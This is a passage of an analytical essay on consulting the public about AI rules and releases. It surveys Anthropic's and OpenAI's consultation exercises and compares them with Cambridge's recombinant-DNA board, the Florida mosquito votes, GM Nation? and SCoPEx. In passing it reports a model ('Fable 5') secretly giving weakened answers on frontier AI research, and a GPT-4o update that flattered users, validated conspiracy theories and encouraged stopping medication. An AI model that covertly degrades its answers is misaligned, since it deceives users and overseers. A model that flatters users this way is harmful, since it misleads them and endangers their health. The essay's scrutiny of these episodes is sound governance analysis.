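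score = *P*(agree | A) × *P*(agree | B).

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. About 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. The rule stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is true for minorities that do not form a group of their own. If 5% of participants have a disability, are spread evenly across both groups, and object to a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

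The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. This is good evidence against the worry that public input makes a model worse. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. Participants whose ideas got into the constitution therefore couldn't know whether the model would follow them.

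The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's commercial models. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) report that company employees still write most of these documents, with some outside consultation but not through a democratic process.

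### How OpenAI used the answers

OpenAI began by offering ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). It said that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being, and that finding better methods mattered more than the specific answers.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that most teams had serious trouble recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This is a problem for a company that wants to consult people once and rely on the answers for years.

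One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly disliked. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models.

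That team ran the 2025 study on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants each read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did not read the Spec itself. OpenAI also had one of its models rank the answers based on its interpretation of the Spec, and participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

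The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. OpenAI chose the requests, and it acknowledged that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model may have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, even where the Spec did not reflect their views.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same change and two ideas that many participants supported but OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI rejected letting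 models write political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and it postponed letting them write erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI had fair reasons not to follow the participants' judgments automatically. Participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without considering how the rule might affect children. But the company could have explained such drawbacks to them and asked again. It also never checked its final proposals with the participants, although 685 of them came back for a later study, so it could have reached many of them.

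Two months after publishing the results, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The consultation probably had little to do with this decision, because the company had already intended to move in this direction before it consulted the participants. Altman defended the plan by saying "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI also has no elected mandate to relax the rules.

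The later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), published about 15,000 criteria for good answers, many of them written by the 2025 participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. The researchers then tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of them new. When two answers scored differently, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

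Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request. They admit that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. They offer both versions as tools for studying disagreement and for measuring how far models' behavior differs from what people want, so the exercise does not commit OpenAI to changing anything. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

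### Discussion before an answer

Polis and OpenAI's ranking task mostly record what people think on their own. Meta's Community Forums come closer to a deliberative poll. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes how organisers recruited representative samples from several countries and gave them briefing materials, and how participants then talked in small groups and questioned experts and policymakers. Siu is the associate director of the Stanford laboratory that helped to run the forums.

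Siu reports that participants in Meta's forums were open to various uses of AI chatbots as long as they were properly informed. A hidden safeguard like the one in Fable 5 seems to conflict with that condition, although the participants did not consider that case. Siu does not name any rule or product that Meta changed because of the forums. Her article begins with news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines, which she calls a reminder that small groups often write such rules in private. Meta had apparently consulted the public on AI without opening up its own rule-writing process.

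The newer forum on AI agents involves several companies, including Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft. Siu hopes it will show them what users want, help them earn trust and support common standards. A joint forum has an advantage over a single company's exercise. If people want agents to ask permission before spending money, a company that adopts the rule alone might lose impatient customers to its rivals, but it would lose nothing if they all adopted it. Siu's list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the strongest publicly available models. The forum is also much more modest than the global consultation on AI that the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed.

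Siu has an interest in the success of these forums, but she writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants governments to give companies incentives to deliberate with the public.

### Why nobody asked about release

CIP's exercise came closest to the question of release because it covered safety in general. But its moderators removed statements they could not act on, giving as an example one person's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Nobody can turn that view into a safety test, but the rule excluded the people most likely to oppose a release. Another statement, ranked 33rd, was that models should be checked after release as well as before, which assumes that they will be released.

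OpenAI restricted its grants to questions about how models behave. It suggested asking, for example, when an AI assistant should give medical advice and whether a model should identify people's race from photographs. It chose such questions because it could test the public's answers by comparing versions of a model that followed different rules. A company can't easily test a dangerous release this way, because if it gave a model with strong hacking skills to only half of its customers, they could use it to attack the other half.

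But OpenAI said in the same announcement that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Three years later, when it began selling GPT-6 Astra, its framework still gave nobody outside the company a vote on those decisions.

The existing methods could have covered some safety-motivated decisions. Fable 5's hidden limit, for example, was a rule about how a model behaves, so Anthropic could have asked the public about it with almost no change to OpenAI's ranking method. It could have described a request for help with frontier AI research and asked people to rank three responses: an open refusal, an answer from an older model with a notice, and a secretly weakened answer.

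Asking the public whether to release a model is harder, because a sensible answer depends on how dangerous the model is and what rival developers will do. People cannot judge that from four sample answers, so they would need briefings and time to question experts, as participants had in Meta's forums.

Companies also have more to lose by asking the public about a release than about a chatbot's tone. They can adjust a tone that participants dislike, but if participants oppose a release, a company may have to choose between losing a large investment and openly defying them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that companies may, intentionally or not, leave contentious subjects out of a consultation and keep to changes that least disrupt their business. They cite interviews with people who work in AI suggesting that companies tend to consult the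 public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom let it help set the agenda.

### How much power did participants have?

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published a much-cited ladder of citizen participation, which ranks ways of involving people by how much power each gives them.

| Rungs, from top to bottom | What participants can do |
|---|---|
| Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Make the decision, or negotiate it with those in charge |
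| Placation, consultation, informing | Learn about the decision, comment or advise, but not make anyone follow the advice |
| Therapy, manipulation | Nothing, because the organisers want to change the participants' views and not the decision |

Arnstein called the middle group, which includes consultation and placation, tokenism. CIP's exercise with OpenAI was consultation. The 2025 study of the Model Spec was closer to placation, because OpenAI adopted some of the participants' ideas but kept what Arnstein called the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of advice.

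Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify. Participants' votes determined the content of the constitution through a formula, so participants had real power over the experimental model. But the researchers chose the formula, the cut-off and which statements to remove, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. For the models Anthropic sold, the exercise was placation at best.

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2025, similarly grades how much authority a company has handed to a democratic process. On its scale, most of these exercises rank only one step above a company deciding alone, because they inform decisions without binding anyone. The scale is useful when applied to each decision separately. Letting the public decide how a chatbot talks about politics, for example, would not make a company's decisions about which models to sell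 any more democratic.

Calling every exercise on the middle rungs a sham would be unfair. The early organisers did not know whether a thousand members of the public could produce usable rules for an AI model, so promising to obey the result would have been reckless. OpenAI said openly that its grants were not binding, and called them "stepping stones" that should complement government regulation without replacing it. Participants can also influence organisers who have promised them nothing, as they did when they steered CIP away from its original plan.

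Giving participants more power is not always better. If Anthropic had bound itself to the public's constitution, 1,002 Americans would have written the rules for users in India and Brazil, who had no say in them. Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, but not whether they represent anyone else or choose well.

The defence that these are early experiments gets weaker each year. In 2026 OpenAI was still publishing prototypes, even though its models had become far more powerful since the first grants. Companies also benefit from appearing to listen, and Partnership on AI's guide for them, *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, lists good publicity among the reasons they consult people. One way to tell a serious consultation from publicity is to look at what the company promised before it saw the answers. OpenAI could have promised to adopt any change that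 70% of participants supported, or to publish its reasons for refusing. It did publish its reasons for turning down tailored political content and postponing erotica, but it was under no obligation to do so.

Even a binding consultation on the Model Spec would not authorize the company to release whatever it likes, and neither would publishing good reasons.

### Orderly panels and open protest

Cohen and Suzor think companies rely too heavily on orderly consultation. They would keep it, but they argue the public must also be able to contest a company's decisions from outside. A company that runs its own consultation can choose the participants and the questions, and a consensus can hide the objections of people who lost the argument or stayed silent. People can also disagree indefinitely about what the public interest requires, so one round of discussion will not settle it.

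They identify three conditions for effective challenges:

- People can organise, so that they don't each have to fight the company alone.
- Several bodies share power and can check one another.
- Outsiders can get information that does not come from the company.

One successful challenge was to the Australian government's "robodebt" scheme. It took direct complaints, a social media campaign, news reports, lawsuits and official inquiries together to expose the scheme's errors and illegality. AI companies face much less of this pressure, partly because most appeals procedures deal with individual complaints and do not let groups challenge a policy.

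Their proposal would suit restricted access well. When Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview, a small hospital had little chance of challenging the choice. An association of rural hospitals might have had the staff to challenge it, if Anthropic had given groups a formal right to object. Cohen and Suzor want opportunities to object to be widely available, not only by invitation.

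Separating powers inside a company is harder. Cohen and Suzor discuss OpenAI's non-profit board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 under a structure meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Pressure from investors and staff soon brought him back. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but it did not give the people affected clear and persuasive reasons. Cohen and Suzor suggest that many partly independent bodies would work better than one with a veto, because they would have to persuade one another. They also recommend protecting auditors and similar staff from arbitrary dismissal.

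Open protest has changed companies' behaviour faster than consultation has. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and people complained that the new version validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). Anthropic took even less time to stop keeping Fable 5's limit secret.

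However, protesters are rarely typical of the public. Later in 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and Fortune reported that users revolted this time because they had lost friendships and romantic relationships with the older model. They had good reason to complain, but people who thought such relationships were unhealthy, or who had never considered the matter, had little reason to start a petition. A representative panel would include all these groups in roughly their true proportions.

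This is the best reply to Cohen and Suzor, who acknowledge that companies pay more attention to groups that bring in a lot of revenue. But it supports using panels alongside protest and does not show that panels can replace it. A company can learn from a panel what a cross-section of people think, then quietly ignore it. Protesters can hurt a company that ignores them, but only if they know about the decision, and a company can release a model to its own staff and keep that secret for months.

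### Reports after release

Dai and colleagues argue that research on democratic AI has focused too much on what happens before a model is released. In a democracy, consent is ongoing, because citizens can object to what their government does and withdraw their support. By analogy, the public needs a way to raise problems with a model already in use.

One proposal would let anyone affected by a model report a bad experience. The organisation in charge would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when it found a serious one. The main precedent is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single case of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination proves little, since it might have happened anyway. When researchers analysed the reports together, they found a raised risk, apparently only in younger men.

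Combining the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to banks, which have to answer them, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from the complaints as a whole. Academics have found worrying patterns in the same data, so the problem is how the bureau uses it. Social media combines complaints crudely, because thousands of similar posts are hard to miss. This works best for faults that are funny or shocking and affect many people, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Posts about a fault that affects only Tagalog speakers might never spread widely enough for the company to notice.

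It also matters who collects the reports. A developer can fix its model quickly and knows exactly when it changed something, but it can ignore the results. An outside body can publish what it finds but can't fix the model. When the non-profit Mozilla collected reports about YouTube's recommendations, it found that the recommendations led to a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

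Reports of harm arrive late for decisions about release, and learning from many small harms will not prevent a single enormous one. Some victims also can't report anything useful because they don't know a model was involved.

Reports are also one-sided, because people can report harm a model causes them but usually not harm they suffer because a company withheld a model. A patient whose hospital was hacked will not know that a restricted model could have found the flaw in time. A developer that relied only on reports might therefore become too cautious.

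Reporting fits staged release better, since the developer can use reports from the first users to decide whether to start the next stage. The stages have to be large enough, though. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000, and 5% of those harmed report it. A first stage with 100,000 users would produce about five reports, which the developer could easily dismiss as isolated complaints. A first stage with ten million users would produce about 500, but by then the fault would have harmed 10,000 people. A developer could reduce this problem by making faults easy to report and deciding before launch how many similar reports would halt the release.

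## What happened when other risky technologies were put to the public first?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents whether scientists could safely do a disputed kind of genetic research there. The residents said yes, with conditions, and the city council turned almost all of the panel's advice into law. Three later attempts to involve the public in decisions about risky technologies went less well.

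| Case | Who had a say | What they said | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA**, Cambridge, 1976–77 | A panel of residents chosen by the city manager | Yes, with conditions | The council made the conditions law |
| **Modified mosquitoes**, Florida Keys, 2016 | Voters in the county and, separately, in the trial neighbourhood | County 58% in favour; neighbourhood 65% against | Officials went ahead, but on other islands |
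| **Genetically modified crops**, Britain, 2003 | Anyone who wanted to take part, plus 77 recruited people | Mostly hostile | The government based its policy on other considerations |
| **SCoPEx balloon flight**, Sweden, 2021 | Nobody in Sweden until the plan was public | Indigenous and environmental groups objected | The launch company cancelled the flight |

### The scientists' own pause

Biologists who work with recombinant DNA join genetic material from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In 1974 some of the field's leaders worried that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill, so they asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, but that nobody should yet attempt the most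 dangerous experiments.

The Asilomar meeting is a good example of how to avoid the unilateralist's curse, since scientists who could each have gone ahead alone adopted a common rule. But the outsiders there were mainly 16 members of the press and four lawyers. The scientists decided how much risk the laboratories' neighbours should bear, and the neighbours in Cambridge later learned of that decision.

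### A hundred hours in Cambridge

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health published safety guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, the strictest. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and its own scientists disagreed sharply about the hazards, according to the newspaper report *One city's concern*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that after two public hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the risks.

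In a letter to the council, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had picked the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted biologists and geneticists, but the city's problem arose because such experts disagreed, and he doubted he could find any who had not already taken sides. So he invited residents from different walks of life, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a hospital board's secretary and a former mayor who ran a business.

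The board was lay in the sense that none of its members did research or had a stake in the experiments. But its chairman was the city's health commissioner, and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Sullivan also hadn't chosen the members at random, and two of them had sat on the city council.

The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and get reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed unanimously in February, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the best-known opponent of the research, voted in favor.

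The board changed how people regarded the NIH's answer, though the city spent six months reaching nearly the same one and the board may have achieved little as a way of finding errors in the guidelines. The council had narrowly supported a moratorium but was now united behind the research. The Harvard Crimson found that the panel had impressed Harvard scientists on both sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, which means much more than praise from the winning side alone. Wald praised its "sober judgement".

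The case is also decent evidence that people without specialist training can judge a technical risk, given enough time and access to experts who disagree. The panel members had to decide whether the proposed precautions were good enough, without having to calculate how likely a microbe was to escape. That task is closer to what Ziosi and colleagues call risk evaluation. But one successful panel can't show how often such panels would succeed, especially when an official hand-picked its members.

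The board could only advise. Its answer became binding because an elected council with authority over the laboratories adopted it. The city then authorised a standing citizens' committee to oversee the research, and by the end of the year three former board members were advising it (Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). A standing committee was sensible because views about the danger were already changing. In December 1977 the NIH held a meeting on whether to relax its guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber (1977), in *Recombinant DNA*). With a one-time panel, the city would have had nobody to ask whether its own conditions still made sense.

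### Two electorates in the Florida Keys

Oxitec, a British company, breeds male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their offspring. It hoped they would shrink the population of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads Zika, and proposed a trial in Key Haven, a small island community in Monroe County, Florida. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district held two non-binding votes in November, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*.

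Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224, while the county voted in favour by 23,218 to 16,912 (Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*). Adding every Key Haven vote to the county's total lowers support only from 57.9% to 57.5%, so a single countywide vote would have hidden the objections of the people who were going to live with the mosquitoes.

Each electorate had a reasonable claim to be the right one. Key Haven would bear any local risk, while the whole county elected the board that had to decide and would benefit if the mosquitoes worked. But under the all-affected principle, even the county was too small. At the time of the vote, all the Zika infections transmitted by mosquitoes within the 50 states had occurred around Miami and Miami Beach, according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*. Miami-Dade County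 was considering using the mosquitoes too, so some of the people with the most to gain from a successful trial had no vote on it.

The two electorates also answered different questions. Key Haven residents voted on a trial "in Key Haven", while voters across the county voted on one "in Monroe County" (CBS Miami's *GMO Mosquito Release Favored In The Florida Keys*). A voter forty miles from Key Haven could support a trial in the county and still not want one on her own street. Both ballots explained that the trial was meant to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries disease, and neither mentioned a possible risk. In a poll, that wording would probably have raised support, but these voters had had months to hear from both sides, and supporters of the trial had put up signs and sent out leaflets.

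Phil Goodman, the chairman of the mosquito control board, thought Key Haven's voters were misinformed about safety. He told KFF Health News he expected the board to go ahead elsewhere in the county. Opponents at the Center for Food Safety pointed out that the board had promised to respect the wishes of affected residents. The board then approved a contract with Oxitec by 3 votes to 2, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. The first releases came in 2021, on other islands in the Keys.

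Moving the trial was a fair compromise. Goodman said that only two precincts in the county had voted against the trial, so the board could avoid the people who had clearly refused and still do the research. But the vote did not clearly show that residents of the new sites consented, because nobody had asked them in 2016 about a trial in their own neighbourhood.

Voters could also remove the commissioners who were consulting them, and the commissioners knew it. Three of the board's five seats were on the same ballot, and one commissioner lost his after 20 years, WLRN (2016) reported. Mosquitoes may not have been the reason. A consultation doesn't give people this power, and an AI company's users can't remove its executives.

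### Who turned up to GM Nation?

Britain's attempt was much larger. By 2001 campaigners had been destroying trial fields of genetically modified (GM) crops, and a government advisory commission recommended a wide public debate before anyone grew the crops commercially. The government agreed, and also commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics. It pledged to take lay views into account along with expert advice, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*

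The debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe its three main parts:

- **Open meetings**, which anyone could attend. There were six national events, about 40 regional ones and more than 600 local ones, with some 20,000 participants in all.
- **A website**, with more than 24,000 visitors. People could fill in a questionnaire there or on paper, and 36,553 did.
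- **Ten closed groups**, with 77 members recruited to reflect the population. They met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings they looked into the subject and kept diaries.

The questionnaire responses were strongly hostile to GM crops. In an opinion piece, The Independent reported that 54% of respondents never wanted them grown in Britain. The 36,553 respondents had chosen to take part, so their answers may not represent public opinion, whereas a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of only about half a percentage point.

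Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, checked this by commissioning a survey in which 1,363 people answered the same attitude questions. They found that the debate's participants were not particularly representative and tended to be more negative about GM food than the public. *GM Food*, a summary by the survey firm Ipsos, reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Between 44% and 56% thought the crops could bring particular benefits, such as helping people in developing countries, but 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects.

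So the debate got the direction of public opinion right, since opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one, but it largely missed the undecided. A government that read only the questionnaires might have concluded that most people had made up their minds against the technology, when many were open to it and wanted better evidence. In the talk *Perceptions and Public Policy*, Pidgeon (2004), one of the evaluators, warns against confusing stakeholders with the public. An AI company that invites comments through its website would probably make the same mistake.

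The closed groups were meant to guard against this problem. Their members also became more sceptical as they learned more, and the organisers concluded that people's concerns grew as they engaged with the issue (Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*). This could mean that informed people have good reasons to object, or it could reflect what the members read. According to GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, the official report admitted that most had relied on second-hand accounts of research, "often from interested parties", without checking them. Cambridge's board members, by contrast, could question scientists on both sides directly. The British groups also had only 77 people, so even a random sample would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

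Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor. Ministers based later policy on other concerns, with no clear input from the results, as some participants had suspected they would. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle. British farmers did not grow it, but that was because its maker withdrew it within weeks, not because of the public debate. When the House of Commons discussed the subject that May, an MP complained that members could not vote on a substantive motion and that the government had made its initial decision long before (Hansard 2004).

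A parliamentary committee had already called the exercise "an opportunity missed", blaming too little money and too tight a deadline (GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003)). A more basic fault was that the organisers did not finish their list of objectives until around the time of the first workshop, and partly because the evaluators had pressed them for one. The government also had no rule for combining the debate with the reviews of science and economics, so ministers could praise the public's contribution and still do whatever they thought best, without having to say how much weight they had given it.

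### A balloon over Saami land

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers eventually wanted to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and observe how it spread, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. They first planned a flight without particles from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, only to test the steering, power and communications.

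Harvard had set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, and the researchers promised not to fly without its formal recommendation. But the reviews the committee planned to finish before deciding on the flight covered finance, law and technical soundness (Klimp, 2020, in *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement*), and did not include talking to anyone in Sweden.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. The Saami Council heard of the flight from campaigners against geoengineering, not from Harvard (Oksanen, 2023, *Dimming the midnight sun?*). The council and three Swedish environmental groups sent the committee an open letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021). They objected that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish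 government or Swedish researchers. They also complained that Harvard had appointed the committee itself and filled it almost entirely with Americans or US residents.

About five weeks later, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, saying that scientists were divided over geoengineering (AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021)). The advisory committee now recommended suspending test flights until it had consulted people in Sweden, but the planned consultation never took place. The researchers suspended the whole project in 2023, and its lead scientist announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing it. Shaw and Stock's statement for Harvard, *An Update on SCoPEx*, does not give his reasons, so although the objection clearly contributed to the flight's cancellation, it may not have ended the experiment.

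The balloon was no more dangerous than many others launched from the same site. The Saami Council was mainly concerned about where the research would lead, and argued that the flight could not be separated from the project's overall aim. People could make the same argument about an AI company's harmless-looking test of a new model, and showing that the test is safe would not settle it.

Oksanen thinks asking earlier would have helped, and contrasts SCoPEx with an Australian experiment in brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers there got consent from the local indigenous organisation, which sent an observer, and the experiment went ahead. The contrast is suggestive, but the projects used different technologies and had different aims. The Saami Council's vice president said that its members had reacted "instinctively" because solar geoengineering went against their view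 of the world, so they might have refused even if they had been asked earlier. An earlier refusal would still have been useful to Harvard, which could have looked for another site before signing an agreement.

It is also hard to know who can consent for a community. Oksanen describes an experiment that added iron to the ocean off Haida Gwaii, in Canada. One of the two Haida band councils approved it, but many Haida people rejected it and felt that the council had not spoken for the majority. The Saami Council and its co-signatories insisted that solar geoengineering must not advance without "full, global consensus". If every community in the world had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, which is the spoiling problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe. One can reject that demand and still think that Harvard should have consulted people in Kiruna first.

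Members of the committee later agreed that it had started too late. Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, notes that the researchers had been designing the experiment for a few years before the committee existed, and that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment within the United States. She still considers the committee's guidance a useful model. Louise Bedsworth, another former chair, worries in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* about what other researchers will learn from the episode. She quotes one of the project's leaders as saying "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

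SCoPEx announced its plans and set up a committee, but its flight was cancelled. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that similar efforts are advancing in less visible settings. This may be the most worrying result of the four cases for anyone who wants AI developers to consult voluntarily. If only open projects face opposition, a developer has a reason to keep quiet, unless everyone must follow the same procedure.

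### Too early or too late

Public bodies often consult after the important choices have been made. Campaigners and companies had spent years hardening their positions before GM Nation? began, and Harvard had an agreement with the launch company before it heard from the Saami. But if public bodies consult much earlier, people may never have heard of the subject. Pidgeon reports that only 19% of 1,005 people in a British survey in January 2004 could offer any definition of nanotechnology.

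Cambridge's timing was better than either because Harvard had a specific plan, the NIH had published rules that the board could criticise, and the university could still change the laboratory. The equivalent time for an AI model might be after the developer knows roughly what the model can do but before it has promised a launch date, a period that can be very short.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

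Geography made these decisions easier. Cambridge could set conditions for laboratories inside the city, and the mosquito board could move its trial to another island. A developer that puts a model on general sale can't confine its effects to one place, because a user anywhere can direct it at a computer anywhere else. A developer could limit exposure by offering a new model first to a hospital group whose staff and patients had agreed to try it, but outsiders would still be exposed if someone stole the model.

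The mosquitoes and their offspring also died quickly, so the district could have ended a bad trial by releasing no more of them. A developer can't end a bad release of model weights by withdrawing them, because the copies people have downloaded still work.

AI release decisions can also move faster than these consultations did. Cambridge took six months from appointing its board to passing the law, and Britain took about two years from the first recommendation to the debate's report. OpenAI put Astra on sale 27 days after saying that the model might have critical hacking ability. The Cambridge board's 100 hours of work would fit into that period, but only if its members already knew the subject and could set aside their other commitments.

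Cambridge's board also worked mostly from published science. Critics with no ties to Harvard's laboratory could read the same papers as its supporters and testify about them. A panel on Mythos Preview would have had to rely heavily on Anthropic's own account, because most of the flaws the model had found were still secret. The Cambridge hearings were useful because well-informed experts disagreed, and a panel can't get much of that disagreement when only one side has seen the evidence.

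Finally, none of these consultations was run by a company selling the product. An elected council, an elected mosquito board and a national government ran their own, and even Harvard, which had an interest in its experiment, handed the review to outsiders. An AI company running its own consultation would be closest to Oxitec writing the ballot, choosing the voters and counting the votes.

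## Can the public be asked when the facts are dangerous or time is short?

William Saunders, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that anyone making a decision that might end in disaster should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. He draws partly on the history of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without most of Congress knowing. He would hide such a project from a legislature only in very rare cases. When a risk faces the whole world, he would ideally also involve people in other countries and try to measure public opinion.

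Saunders accepts that a wider process may take too long or give information to enemies, and that sometimes nobody can think of a realistic process that would be more legitimate. But he thinks a developer that cites secrecy should at least have a specific threat model based on current intelligence, which would presumably set out who might learn the secret and what they could do with it. A developer can also avoid revealing secrets by asking people about hypothetical cases before any of them is possible.

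Saunders's minimum is to involve people who have no conflict of interest, which excludes anyone with a lot of money or power at stake. He also distrusts people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. Anthropic arguably meets this minimum when outside experts comment on a Risk Report, if commenting counts as involvement.

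### A smaller circle of judges

In the discussion under Saunders's post, some readers doubted that broad authority is worth having. One quoted Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong and thinks many well-intentioned organisations make a major mistake by trying to answer to a vague idea of "the public". When somebody misunderstands a statement, the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until a public-relations department handles everything and outsiders learn almost nothing. A large audience also tends to judge by the few values that all its members share, so an organisation that answers to it can't easily follow a more complicated principle, even a better one.

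Habryka would rather answer to a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a non-profit's board, who examine the organisation closely and in a way that outsiders can follow. He warns that a group can be too small or too like-minded to notice when the organisation contradicts itself.

Saunders replied that his principle was under-defined and perhaps too idealistic, and that he had become less optimistic about it. He still wanted to know whether a company was trying at all to answer to a wider group of people.

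Habryka's proposal is a good way to keep a company honest, but it doesn't give anyone outside the circle a reason to accept the company's decision. If a board of excellent auditors approves a dangerous release, the people it endangers still haven't agreed to it. Another commenter would rely less on authority and more on informing people. They expect natural mechanisms to prevent huge problems if the public knows what the models can do, how employees can raise the alarm, how the company judges safety and what it concluded. Something like this happened with Fable 5's hidden limit, although the people who objected were unusually well placed to do so.

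A third commenter would look at how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, and how far they agreed. They could accept a risky project if the developer had published its safety case and academics around the world mostly found it convincing. If the only experts who had studied the case were company employees and about ten advisers with security clearances, they would start to wonder whether their own side was in the wrong.

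### The encryption findings of December 2026

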